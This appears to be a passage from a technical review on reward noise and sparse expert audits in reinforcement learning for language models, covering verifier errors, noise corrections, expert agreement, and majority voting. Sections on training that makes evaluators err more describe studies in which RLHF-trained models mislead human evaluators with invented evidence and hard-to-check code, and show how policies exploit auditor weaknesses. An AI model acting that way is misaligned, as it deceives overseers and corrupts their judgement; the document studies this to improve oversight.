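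Plesner and colleagues randomized the error again each time a prompt came up, so the errors on a given prompt tend to cancel over a long run. A wrong answer key, by contrast, is wrong every time, so every correct answer to that prompt fails, making the sensitivity 0, and an answer that repeats the key's mistake passes. J is therefore negative on that prompt if the policy sometimes makes that mistake, even if J averaged over all prompts is well above zero. According to Rad and colleagues' analysis, training should then drive the policy away from the correct answer. The wrong keys in the mathematics experiment were also mistakes that the model tended to make, and its average training reward was 149% higher with the wrong key than with the correct one.

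An expert's slips of attention would be random, like the coin tosses. A misconception about the subject would act like a wrong key, because the expert would repeat the mistake on every answer of the same kind.

### Real verifiers

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, screened 52 language models as verifiers and selected 12 for training experiments. The tasks were medical questions from the HealthBench benchmark and legal and financial questions from PRBench. The verifier decided which criteria in a marking scheme each answer met. Three of the strongest models of the time, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, served as reference judges. The study measured the verifiers against these judges' verdicts and also used the judges to score the trained policies.

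A verifier's agreement with the reference judges only partly predicted the training results. The study measures agreement by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity into a score from 0 to 1. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B had an F1 of 0.76 and produced one of the best policies. Qwen3 8B had about the same F1, but the policy trained on its verdicts ended up below the untrained model. LFM2 24B, a much weaker verifier with an F1 of 0.54, slightly improved an 8-billion-parameter policy but left a 1.7-billion-parameter policy well below its starting point.

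The connection is loose partly because GRPO learns only from differences between answers to the same prompt. A verifier can make many mistakes that leave those differences unchanged, or a few that reverse them. F1 also weights every criterion equally, while the reward does not.

In the study, grading a thousand medical tasks cost about $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. Across all the tasks, policies trained with Gemma scored on average 1 point below those trained with the best verifier tested. However, Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma after seeing the training results, trained no policy with a reference judge, and did not repeat runs to measure chance variation. The reference judges are also models, so a policy that learned to exploit a weakness they shared with its verifier would still score higher. Two human reviewers found no mistakes in 50 of Opus's verdicts,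 which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. Plesner and the co-authors on both papers all list an affiliation with Handshake AI, a company with a commercial interest in how accurate verifiers need to be.

The earlier coding study gave less encouraging results for cheap verifiers. Two language models predicted test results instead of running the tests. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 0.871, close to the clean score of 0.900. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's own scores kept rising. Both judges passed more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. Each judge was used in only one training run.

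### Does the kind of error explain the conflict?

Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the disagreement disappears once random errors are separated from systematic ones. Their best evidence is a controlled study by Egashira and co-authors, who trained models on simple arithmetic tasks. With accurate rewards, the model solved 85.6% of problems at the first attempt. It solved only 0.6% when the verifier also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", and 64.3% when the verifier accepted wrong answers beginning with "Certainly". Random errors mostly delayed learning, and the model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

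This distinction explains why fresh coin tosses and fixed wrong keys gave such different results, but it is less useful for predicting how large the damage will be. Some systematic errors are nearly harmless. In one study in the survey, leaky unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but moved held-out accuracy by only 0.20. Random errors can do much more damage. When El Mansouri and co-authors flipped rewards independently, the loss ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model. Their runs had a fixed length, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and no clipping. Restoring the clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points of the loss. Lv and co-authors flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, although J is 0.4 at that rate and the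 theory predicts only slower learning.

The choice of model may also make training look more tolerant of errors than it is. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Researchers still disagree about why, but one possible explanation is that the model had already seen many of the test problems. If a model can improve without any information about correctness, its improvement under 20% noise is weak evidence that training tolerates the noise. Zhu and Kang used the same model, but they included competition problems published after its release.

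The experiments suggest that a policy usually still improves despite random errors as long as J is well above zero, though often more slowly and to a lower final score. Errors that recur on the same prompts, or that follow a feature the policy can reproduce, do not average out.

### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows how often the expert errs might try to correct the reward for those errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives two ways to do this when the verifier's chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is correct. If α is the false-acceptance rate and β is the false-rejection rate, then J = 1 − α − β.

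The backward correction inverts the errors:

1. The observed reward r averages α for a wrong output and α + J for a correct one.
2. Subtracting α turns these averages into 0 and J.
3. Dividing by J turns them into 0 and 1, the true rewards.

The corrected reward is therefore (r − α)/J. It needs both error rates, and when J is small the division magnifies the noise.

The forward correction replaces the reward that multiplies s in the policy gradient. An accepted output gets the weight β and a rejected one gets β − 1. For a correct output the average weight is

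(1 − β) × β + β × (β − 1) = 0,

and for a wrong output it is

α × β + (1 − α) × (β − 1) = −J.

The method requires only β. On average, its update pushes down the probability of wrong outputs with strength J and does not directly push on correct ones. Because probabilities sum to 1, correct outputs become more likely, and the average update is J times the true gradient.

For the expert in the running example, α is 0.20 and β is 0.05:

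| Method | If accepted | If rejected | Average, correct output | Average, wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Backward | 1.07 | −0.27 | 1 | 0 |
| Forward | 0.05 | −0.95 | 0 | −0.75 |

The forward weights are the uncorrected rewards minus 0.95. The backward rewards are the uncorrected rewards, shifted and then divided by 0.75. Neither method therefore changes the direction of the average gradient, which was already correct. But the backward method restores the gradient's size, which helps when training includes a fixed penalty, or when J differs between subjects and the developer knows its value in each.

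GRPO's normalisation would cancel even these changes. Cai and colleagues therefore pass the corrected numbers to the algorithm directly, bypassing that step.

#### Wrong assumptions about the errors

Suppose the developer uses α′ and β′ instead of the true rates, and let J′ = 1 − α′ − β′. The backward reward then averages

(α − α′)/J′ + (J/J′) × t.

Only the second term affects the gradient, and it scales the signal by J/J′. If J is 0.75 and the developer assumes 0.5, both signal and noise are 1.5 times as large as they should be. The gradient's direction reverses only if J′ has the wrong sign, but the rewards grow without limit as J′ approaches zero. In the forward method, a wrong β′ shifts every weight by the same amount and doesn't change the average gradient.

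Experiments support this. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 10% false acceptances and 20% false rejections, and tested the corrections with assumed error rates up to 10 percentage points too high or too low. The backward correction held up when the assumed rates were too low but deteriorated when they were too high. The forward correction's results barely changed.

The gains were modest with real verifier errors. A rule-based checker scored the answers, and TinyV, a small language model, re-examined a random sample of the rejected ones to estimate β. The forward correction raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points in four models, compared with training on the checker's uncorrected rewards.

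Errors that depended on format produced a more surprising result. The verifier rejected 5% of correct answers in ordinary formats and 45% in others, such as decimals. Uncorrected training scored 17.6%, below the untrained model's 20.3%, while the backward and forward corrections reached 31.2% and 31.9%. The error model is unlikely to explain this gain. Cai and colleagues treat the errors as having one average rate, and a single-rate correction shifts and scales all rewards in the same way, so it cannot remove the verifier's bias towards some formats. The gain may instead come from bypassing GRPO's normalisation, but the experiment does not test this separately.

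Zhu and Kang tested forward correction with an answer key in which half the answers were wrong and stayed wrong throughout training. Even when given the true noise rate, the correction had no consistent advantage over plain GRPO. It also failed to help consistently on the human errors in BIRD, where models remained 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on corrected examples. Shifting all rewards by the same amount cannot help on a prompt where a wrong answer earns more than the right one.

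### From noisy verifiers to sparse audits

In these experiments, the noisy source scores every output, whereas in the debiased reward an expert's mistakes affect only the audited outputs and are multiplied by 1/p. The average is the same in both cases, so the conclusion about the sign of J also applies to the debiased reward when the algorithm uses rewards without normalising them, but the measured tolerances do not, because they depend on how much noise a run of limited length can tolerate.

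The expert in the running example mislabels 11% of outputs. If the expert labelled everything, the mistakes would add 0.11 to the mean squared error of the reward. If each output has a 5% chance of being audited (p = 0.05), they add 0.11/0.05 = 2.2. Auditing also makes the mistakes rarer but larger. In a group of 16 outputs, full labelling gives an 85% chance of at least one mistake, and each mistake moves a reward by 1. With 5% audits, only about 8% of groups contain a mistake, but each mistake moves a reward by 20. A loss of less than a point under 20% noise is therefore weak evidence about audits by an expert who is wrong 20% of the time.

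None of the experiments above trains a policy on sparse audits that are weighted by 1/p and sometimes wrong. Cai and colleagues sample rejected answers at random and divide by the sampling rate, but they use the result only to estimate β, smoothed over many steps, and never as a reward. Egashira and co-authors replaced their exploitable verifier with an always accurate one on some training steps, without 1/p weighting. According to Gupta and Joshi, doing this on every tenth step meant that training was delayed instead of reaching a plateau, but preventing a collapse required it on every second step. Li and colleagues did weight the audits in their arithmetic experiment, but their check was also accurate. A direct test could repeat that experiment with some of the audit verdicts flipped, at random in one run and only for answers with a recognisable feature in another.

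## How often do experts err, and can a trained model make them err more?

The expert in the running example has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, but these numbers are invented. Measuring a real expert's error rate requires knowing the true verdicts, and in most audit schemes nobody does. Many studies therefore report how often two experts agree, which can be measured without knowing who is right.

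### Agreement between experts

For *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether five language models had answered clinical questions correctly. On average, two physicians gave the same verdict on 84.1% of the answers. Some of this agreement is luck, because two people who both pass most answers will often agree even if they guess. Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

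kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The physicians' average was 0.61.

Agreement rates also set a lower limit on error. If two pass/fail verdicts on the same answer differ, exactly one of them is wrong, so the average error rate of two experts is

half the rate of disagreement + the share of answers on which both are wrong.

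The physicians disagreed on 15.9% of the answers. If every answer has a true verdict, they were wrong at least 8% of the time on average. If they also err independently and equally often on every answer, their error rate is 8.7%. The rate could be much higher if physicians tend to make the same mistakes, because shared mistakes don't show up as disagreement.

If two experts like the one in the running example erred independently, they would agree on 81.5% of answers, with a kappa of 0.59. The invented expert is therefore about as consistent as the real physicians.

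How often experts agree depends heavily on what they are judging. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) compared two expert annotators who classified how language models reply when a user disputes their answer. The annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether a reply contained an explicit apology, but only 69% of the time on whether the model had maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim.

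### Mistakes in tests that experts had approved

A later, more thorough review can find mistakes that the first experts all made. Such reviews are rare for expert labels on model outputs, but in 2026 two organisations re-examined well-known tests that experts had built or screened.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* later reported that, after human review, Epoch had corrected 135 of 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. A problem can contain a wording error and still have a correct answer key, so the share of wrong keys may be lower.

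SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems, each with tests that check whether a proposed fix is correct. To create it in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidates and discarded those judged flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit of 138 of the 500 problems, which the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That rate does not apply to the whole set, because models tend to fail problems with broken tests. But even if the other 362 problems were flawless, 16% of the approved set had serious flaws.

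Most of these flaws cause false rejections. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the description did not mention. One set of tests failed any solution that lacked a function named `get_annotation`. A policy trained on verdicts like these would earn more reward by guessing the original programmers' choices than by writing a different but equally good fix.

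In that audit, OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but it later audited that test too and stopped recommending it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of all tasks to be broken, while panels of five engineers judged 34.1% to be. The two reviews differed most on tests so lenient that incomplete solutions pass, which the engineers reported as the most common problem in 9.4% of tasks and the agents in 4.1%. A separate audit of the full set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, a category that excludes lenient tests.

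These rates show that a large share of difficult test items can contain errors even after several qualified people approve them. They are not estimates of how often an expert audit goes wrong, because designing a test is different from judging a single output. An error in a test item recurs every time the item is used, like the wrong answer keys that Zhu and Kang studied.

### When there is no true verdict

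The expert error y − t is defined only if there is a true reward t. A program either meets its specification or doesn't, even if nobody has checked. On other questions, two experts can disagree without either being mistaken.

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), eight physicians read 50 clinical cases and marked whether each possible choice promoted a given value, violated it, or was neutral. Pairs of physicians agreed on 59.0% of the marks. When they disagreed, usually one marked the choice neutral and the other did not. They rarely disagreed about whether a choice promoted or violated a value.

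Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts who scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. They argue that such judgements may have no single stable standard, and that even one expert's standard can change over time. They also tried to make a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, reproduce each expert's scores. Accuracy fell for seven of the nine when the model was given the expert's written criteria as well as their professional background. The experts may have been unable to put their full standard into words. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria may also be rationalisations, because the experts wrote them after scoring the proposals.

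Human judgement can partly determine which verdict is correct. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) argue in *PrivacyAlign* that people's expectations help define what counts as a privacy violation. They recruited 599 annotators online to judge messages written by AI agents. Two annotators agreed 78.4% of the time on whether a message leaked sensitive information, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.56. They agreed 75.8% of the time on whether a message omitted relevant information, but kappa was only 0.12. It was so low because annotators marked just 16.5% of messages as omitting something, and two people who marked that share at random would agree 72% of the time.

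When experts disagree about an output, the debiased reward estimates the share of them who would pass it. Suppose the developer sends each audited output to one expert drawn at random from a pool, and a share m of the pool would pass a given output. The label y and the debiased reward then both average m. If the developer defines the true reward as the pool's average opinion, the label has no bias. It is noisier, though, because one expert's verdict has a variance of m(1 − m) around m. With m = 0.7 and an audit probability of p = 0.05, this adds m(1 − m)/p = 4.2 to the variance of the reward.

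A different pool would give a different m. Jha (2026, *Whose Gold?*) analysed MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons between pairs of model responses. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the comparisons. Jha then selected the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. These were probably easier than average, but the crowdworkers' verdict still differed from the experts' on 23.6% of them, including 9.2% on which the two groups preferred opposite responses.

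These differences did not change the ranking of the six models in the collection, because they mostly cancelled in each model's average. Training uses each label separately, so the differences may not cancel there, but Jha did not train a model to test this. Jha also found that three language models used as judges agreed with the crowd 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts. In a debiased reward, the same judge would therefore look more biased if experts audited it than if crowdworkers did. The correction would move the policy towards the opinions of whichever group the developer had hired.

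Training can also exaggerate a small majority among experts. If 55% of the pool prefers cautious medical advice and 45% prefers direct advice, the policy gets the most reward by always being cautious, so without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, it learns to give cautious advice every time.

### Training that makes evaluators err more

The agreement rates above come from experts judging a fixed set of outputs. During training, the outputs change in response to the verdicts, which can change how often the experts err.

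*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to show systematically that a standard training method can make human evaluators err more. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model to imitate human ratings, then trains the policy on the reward model's scores. Wen and colleagues used tasks with known answers to compare evaluators' verdicts on outputs from before and after RLHF.

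In the reading task, Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One version learned from a reward model trained on human ratings of similar arguments, and another from a reward model trained on the general preferences of chatbot users. The evaluators were 35 freelancers, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage.

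In the programming task, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote solutions to algorithmic problems. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model. They instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest of a problem's tests, because they had observed that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. This reward correlated with human verdicts almost as well (0.59) as two humans' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The evaluators were ten engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes per program and could write and run tests.

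| Task and source of the training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, chatbot users' preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.3 points |

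Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The middle column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain the rise. In the first row, the evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss.

The evaluators tried at least as hard when judging the trained model. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both times, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, so the effect was not caused by a few gullible people.

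After training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and evaluators found its invented evidence more convincing. In one case it made up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on testing. Its wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote, whereas the untrained model's wrong programs usually failed the first one. One misleading program passed only 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

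When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models' accuracy improved and their wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. So the flawed reward was probably responsible, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

This experiment differs from an expert audit in two ways, which have opposite implications for how often the expert would err. The evaluators' verdicts never entered the training reward, so the models learned to mislead them only indirectly, through a proxy. The debiased reward includes the expert's own verdict, which gives the policy a more direct incentive to mislead the expert. However, the evaluators were generalists and students working quickly, and a specialist with more time might have caught more of the errors.

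### Why the correction rewards persuasion

An output's average reward is t + (y − t), so a policy can raise its reward by producing outputs that deserve a higher reward or outputs that the expert overrates. The correction passes on both gains in full, however good the judge is.

An expert's specificity is an average over the wrong outputs that the policy currently writes. Training can therefore lower it without any change in the expert. Take the earlier example of polished answers, which made up a quarter of the wrong answers and passed 65% of the time, against 5% for plain ones. When training includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to

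(starting probability) × e^(average reward/β).

With β = 0.5, this multiplies the weight of a polished wrong answer by e^1.3 = 3.67 and the weight of a plain one by e^0.1 = 1.11. For each prompt, the share of wrong answers that are polished rises from 25% to 53%, and the expert's specificity falls from 0.80 to 0.63. The expert is as likely as before to pass any given answer, but sees more answers that are hard to judge.

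This calculation requires only that some wrong answers pass more often than others and that the policy can produce more of those that do. The policy doesn't need a model of the expert or a goal of deceiving anyone.

### Two policies and one expert

The running example now has a second policy. Policy A, the original, gets 60% of its outputs correct. Policy B gets 58% correct, and its mistakes are more convincing, which lowers the expert's specificity from 0.80 to 0.65.

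| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 60% | 58% |
| Expert's sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Expert's specificity | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Correct and passed | 57.0% | 55.1% |
| Wrong and passed | 8.0% | 14.7% |
| Average debiased reward | 65.0% | 69.8% |
| Wrong outputs among those passed | 12% | 21% |

The debiased reward puts B 4.8 points ahead of A, although B is 2 points worse, so a training run that turned A into B would look like steady progress. Even if a perfect judge scored A at 60% and B at 58%, the correction would add 5 points to A and 11.8 to B, reversing their correct order.

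More audits make the developer more likely to choose the wrong policy, B. Suppose the judge scores 10,000 outputs from each policy and, as before, disagrees with the expert on a quarter of the audited ones. The developer then prefers B about 76% of the time with 100 audits per policy, 94% with 500, and almost always with 5,000.

The assumed 15-point drop in specificity is smaller than any that Wen and colleagues measured, which ranged from 18 to 24 points. A much smaller drop would still be enough for B to overtake A, which happens once the expert's specificity on B's outputs falls below about 0.76.

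### Do time, skill and tools protect the expert?

A defender of sparse audits can reply that checking fewer outputs lets experts work slowly and carefully. If 10,000 outputs need labels and the budget is 500 hours, experts who label everything have three minutes per output, the same as the evaluators had in the reading task. If they audit only 5%, they have an hour for each. A specialist with an hour and software to test claims should be harder to fool than a freelancer with three minutes.

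The reply depends on the expert taking extra care, because making audits rare doesn't by itself stop the policy from learning to mislead the expert. Dividing by the audit probability p keeps the policy's average incentive to mislead the same at any audit rate. Rarer audits make the reward noisier, so the policy may take longer to find a weakness in the expert, but it also takes longer to unlearn the mistakes the expert catches.

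Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Looks Fine to Me* that care helps. They observed 36 people with at least basic Python skills supervising a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the visible checks did not detect, such as a billing function that ignored refunds. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent. They noticed 32 of the 71 planted defects and fixed 28, so as pass/fail auditors they would have had a specificity of about 0.45 on these tasks.

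Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. This doesn't establish that spending more time improves detection, since people who find a defect also need time to fix it.

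Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their earlier work. Practice may account for part of the gain. The researchers could give this feedback only because they knew where the defects were, whereas an expert in an ordinary audit scheme never learns which verdicts were wrong.

Participants usually checked the code, but often in ways that could not reveal the defect. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required checks. This extra work produced evidence that exposed the defect in only 35 of those cases, and participants misread the evidence in 5 of the 35. For instance, testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed that the billing function ignored refunds, but rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily have done so.

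Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. They failed to resolve a silent defect 43 times, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A scheme that asked experts to refer their uncertain verdicts to someone else would have missed most of these failures.

Experts may also become less vigilant as a policy improves. After a task in which the agent's code visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the defect came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The second group had just six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds more widely, experts would be less alert when auditing a mostly correct policy than when auditing a poor one.

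An expert could become more lenient as the policy improves, even without getting careless. Suppose an expert notices an oddity in an output that is five times as common in wrong outputs as in correct ones. If 60% of the policy's outputs are correct, this output has a 77% chance of being wrong, and the expert should fail it. If 95% are correct, the chance is only 21%, and the same reasoning leads the expert to pass it. This minimises mistaken verdicts, but it also lowers specificity, and so rewards the policy for the wrong outputs that remain.

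In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that GPT-4's answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". The first study recruited 192 people online to discuss difficult questions with the model, on topics outside their expertise. Some first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which improved their accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

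In the second study, participants became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. One group also received research guidance from the model that had written the answers, but this gave no overall advantage either. Extra time for research therefore does not reliably correct a mistaken first impression. Neither study trained a model to be convincing, and the participants were not specialists, so the results show the limits of extra effort but not the effects of training.

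Recchia and colleagues also re-analysed an earlier experiment with more optimistic results, in which people working with a model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. They concluded that some of the gain probably came from knowledge that the people had and the model lacked. This supports using specialists, but it also suggests that their advantage will shrink as the policy learns more of what they know.

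The evidence on tools is mixed. The AI-assisted review of FrontierMath found many errors in problems that expert mathematicians had already vetted. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, AI agents found most of the broken tasks but missed many tests that the engineers noticed were lenient enough to let wrong outputs pass. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment could run programs, but the trained model's code often passed their tests anyway. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It did little better than chance on their model, although a similar detector had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them.

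The two-policy example gives a rough estimate of how much the expert would have to improve. Suppose that more time and better tools divide the expert's false acceptances by the same factor k for both policies, while sensitivity stays at 0.95. Policy A then scores 57.0 + 8.0/k and policy B scores 55.1 + 14.7/k, so A scores higher only if k is greater than 3.5. The expert would have to pass fewer than 6% of A's wrong outputs and fewer than 10% of B's. Among the people supervising the coding agent, beginners left silent defects unresolved 1.9 times as often as advanced programmers did, and participants left them unresolved 1.5 times as often before feedback as after it. Those defects were planted and may be harder or easier to find than a trained policy's mistakes, but both ratios are well below 3.5.

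## Does pooling several auditors remove their errors?

If one expert passes too many wrong outputs, a developer can send each audited output to several experts and combine their verdicts, most obviously by averaging them. Averaging makes the label less noisy but doesn't change the bias of the debiased reward. If a share m of the pool would pass a given output, averaging k verdicts divides the label's variance of m(1 − m) by k, but the expected label is still m.

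Pooling auditors can reduce bias only if the rule for combining their verdicts does more than average them. The most common such rule is majority voting, which passes an output if more than half of the auditors pass it. Using a panel also reduces the number of outputs that can be audited. With three experts per output and the same total number of verdicts, the audit probability falls from p = 0.05 to 0.017, and a wrong majority verdict then moves the reward by 60 instead of 20.

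### Condorcet's argument

The case for majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who proved the first jury theorem in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it concerns a majority vote between two options by voters who are competent and independent. In its simplest form, every voter is right with the same probability c, and one voter's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. A majority of three is then right with probability

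c³ + 3c²(1 − c).

If three auditors are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 78% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as the group grows. Pooling lowers accuracy when each auditor is right less than half the time. At 40% individual accuracy, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, and larger groups are right even less often.

In a handbook chapter also called *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann defend the conclusion that larger groups are more reliable, but they call the infallibility of huge groups "an artifact of unjustified premises". They also see a basic tension between competence and independence. For expert auditors, this tension could come partly from training, which makes them competent but may also teach them all the same mistakes.

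In the running example, 60% of the outputs are correct, and each auditor has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. The table compares one auditor with a majority of three. In the last column, the auditors still make false rejections independently, but all three accept the same wrong outputs.

| Share of all outputs | One auditor | Three, all errors independent | Three, false acceptances shared |
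|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but passed | 8.0% | 4.2% | 8.0% |
| Correct but failed | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Mistaken labels in total | 11.0% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Pass rate (truth: 60%) | 65.0% | 63.7% | 67.6% |

When auditors err independently, their majority vote makes fewer than half as many mistakes as a single auditor, but its pass rate is still 3.7 points too high. When auditors share false acceptances, the majority's individual labels are more accurate than a single auditor's, but its pass rate is further from the truth. This is because pooling removed only the false rejections, which had been offsetting some of the false acceptances.

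Agreement between auditors is also much weaker evidence that an output is correct when the auditors share errors. Among outputs that all three auditors pass, 0.6% are wrong if the errors are independent and 13% if the false acceptances are shared. A second reviewer who checks only the outputs auditors disagree on would never see these.

### When most auditors fall for the same thing

Auditors who all accept the same wrong answers are an extreme case. In the earlier example of polished answers, a quarter of the wrong answers are polished, and an auditor passes 65% of those and 5% of the plain ones. Even if auditors judge each output separately, their errors are correlated because they all find polished answers harder to judge. The table shows how often each kind of answer passes under different voting rules when auditors judge separately.

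| Rule | Correct | Polished wrong | Plain wrong | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 95% | 65% | 5% | 65.0% |
| Majority of three | 99% | 72% | 1% | 67.0% |
| Majority of nine | 100% | 83% | 0% | 68.3% |
| All three must pass it | 86% | 27% | 0% | 54.2% |

Each auditor is more likely to be wrong than right on polished wrong answers, so by Condorcet's theorem, adding auditors makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A very large panel would pass every polished wrong answer, and its overall pass rate would be 70%.

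Voting helps against weaknesses that only a minority of auditors share. If a third of auditors fall for a trick, it works on a randomly chosen auditor 33% of the time, on the majority of a panel of three 26% of the time, and on the majority of a panel of nine 14% of the time. A policy trained on majority verdicts therefore gains less from exploiting one auditor's quirks and more from exploiting weaknesses that most auditors share.

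Training magnifies the difference between the rules. With the same penalty as before (β = 0.5), the best policy shifts its wrong answers towards polished ones until a single auditor passes 37% of all its wrong answers. A majority of three passes 42%, so adding two auditors makes the outcome worse.

Requiring all three auditors to pass an output reduces the figure to 10%. The rule also fails more correct answers, so the estimated pass rate is too low, but this only shrinks the gradient if all kinds of correct answers are failed equally often. It causes a problem when auditors distrust a particular kind of correct answer. If each auditor independently passes an unorthodox but valid proof 60% of the time, all three pass it only 22% of the time, and the policy learns to avoid such proofs. The rule also doesn't catch an output that fools all three auditors.

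### Estimating auditors' errors without knowing the truth

Majority voting gives every auditor the same weight and does not measure how accurate each one is. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates from the verdicts alone. Dawid and Skene applied the method to medical records, in which several observers report on the same patient and nobody knows the true answer.

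In their model, every item has a hidden true category. Each observer has a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities of each verdict given each true category. For pass/fail audits, the table contains the auditor's sensitivity and specificity and their complements. The model's crucial assumption is that verdicts are independent given the truth, so once the true category is fixed, knowing one observer's verdict doesn't help predict another's.

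The estimation alternates between two steps, after a rough initial guess such as the share of auditors who passed each output:

1. Treat the current probabilities that outputs are correct as fractional labels. From them, compute the share of correct outputs and each auditor's confusion matrix.
2. Use these rates and Bayes' rule to recompute the probability that each output is correct.

The procedure stops when the numbers settle. Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure". In the running example, an output that two auditors pass and one fails ends up with a probability of being correct of

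(0.60 × 0.95² × 0.05)/(0.60 × 0.95² × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.20² × 0.80) = 0.68.

#### Why three auditors can be enough

Estimating the auditors' errors without any verified labels requires at least three auditors. Three pass/fail verdicts can form eight patterns, whose frequencies must sum to 1, so the data provide seven independent numbers. This matches the number of unknowns: the share of correct outputs, three sensitivities and three specificities. Two auditors would provide only three numbers for five unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method with only two language models as annotators, and relied on 400 human labels to start the estimation.

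The solution is easiest to follow when the auditors are equally accurate. Let g be the share of correct outputs and J = sensitivity + specificity − 1, as before. If errors are independent given the truth, two auditors agree more often than chance only because both respond to the truth. The covariance of their verdicts is therefore

g(1 − g)J².

The corresponding quantity for all three auditors, the average product of their verdicts' deviations from the pass rate, is

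g(1 − g)(1 − 2g)J³.

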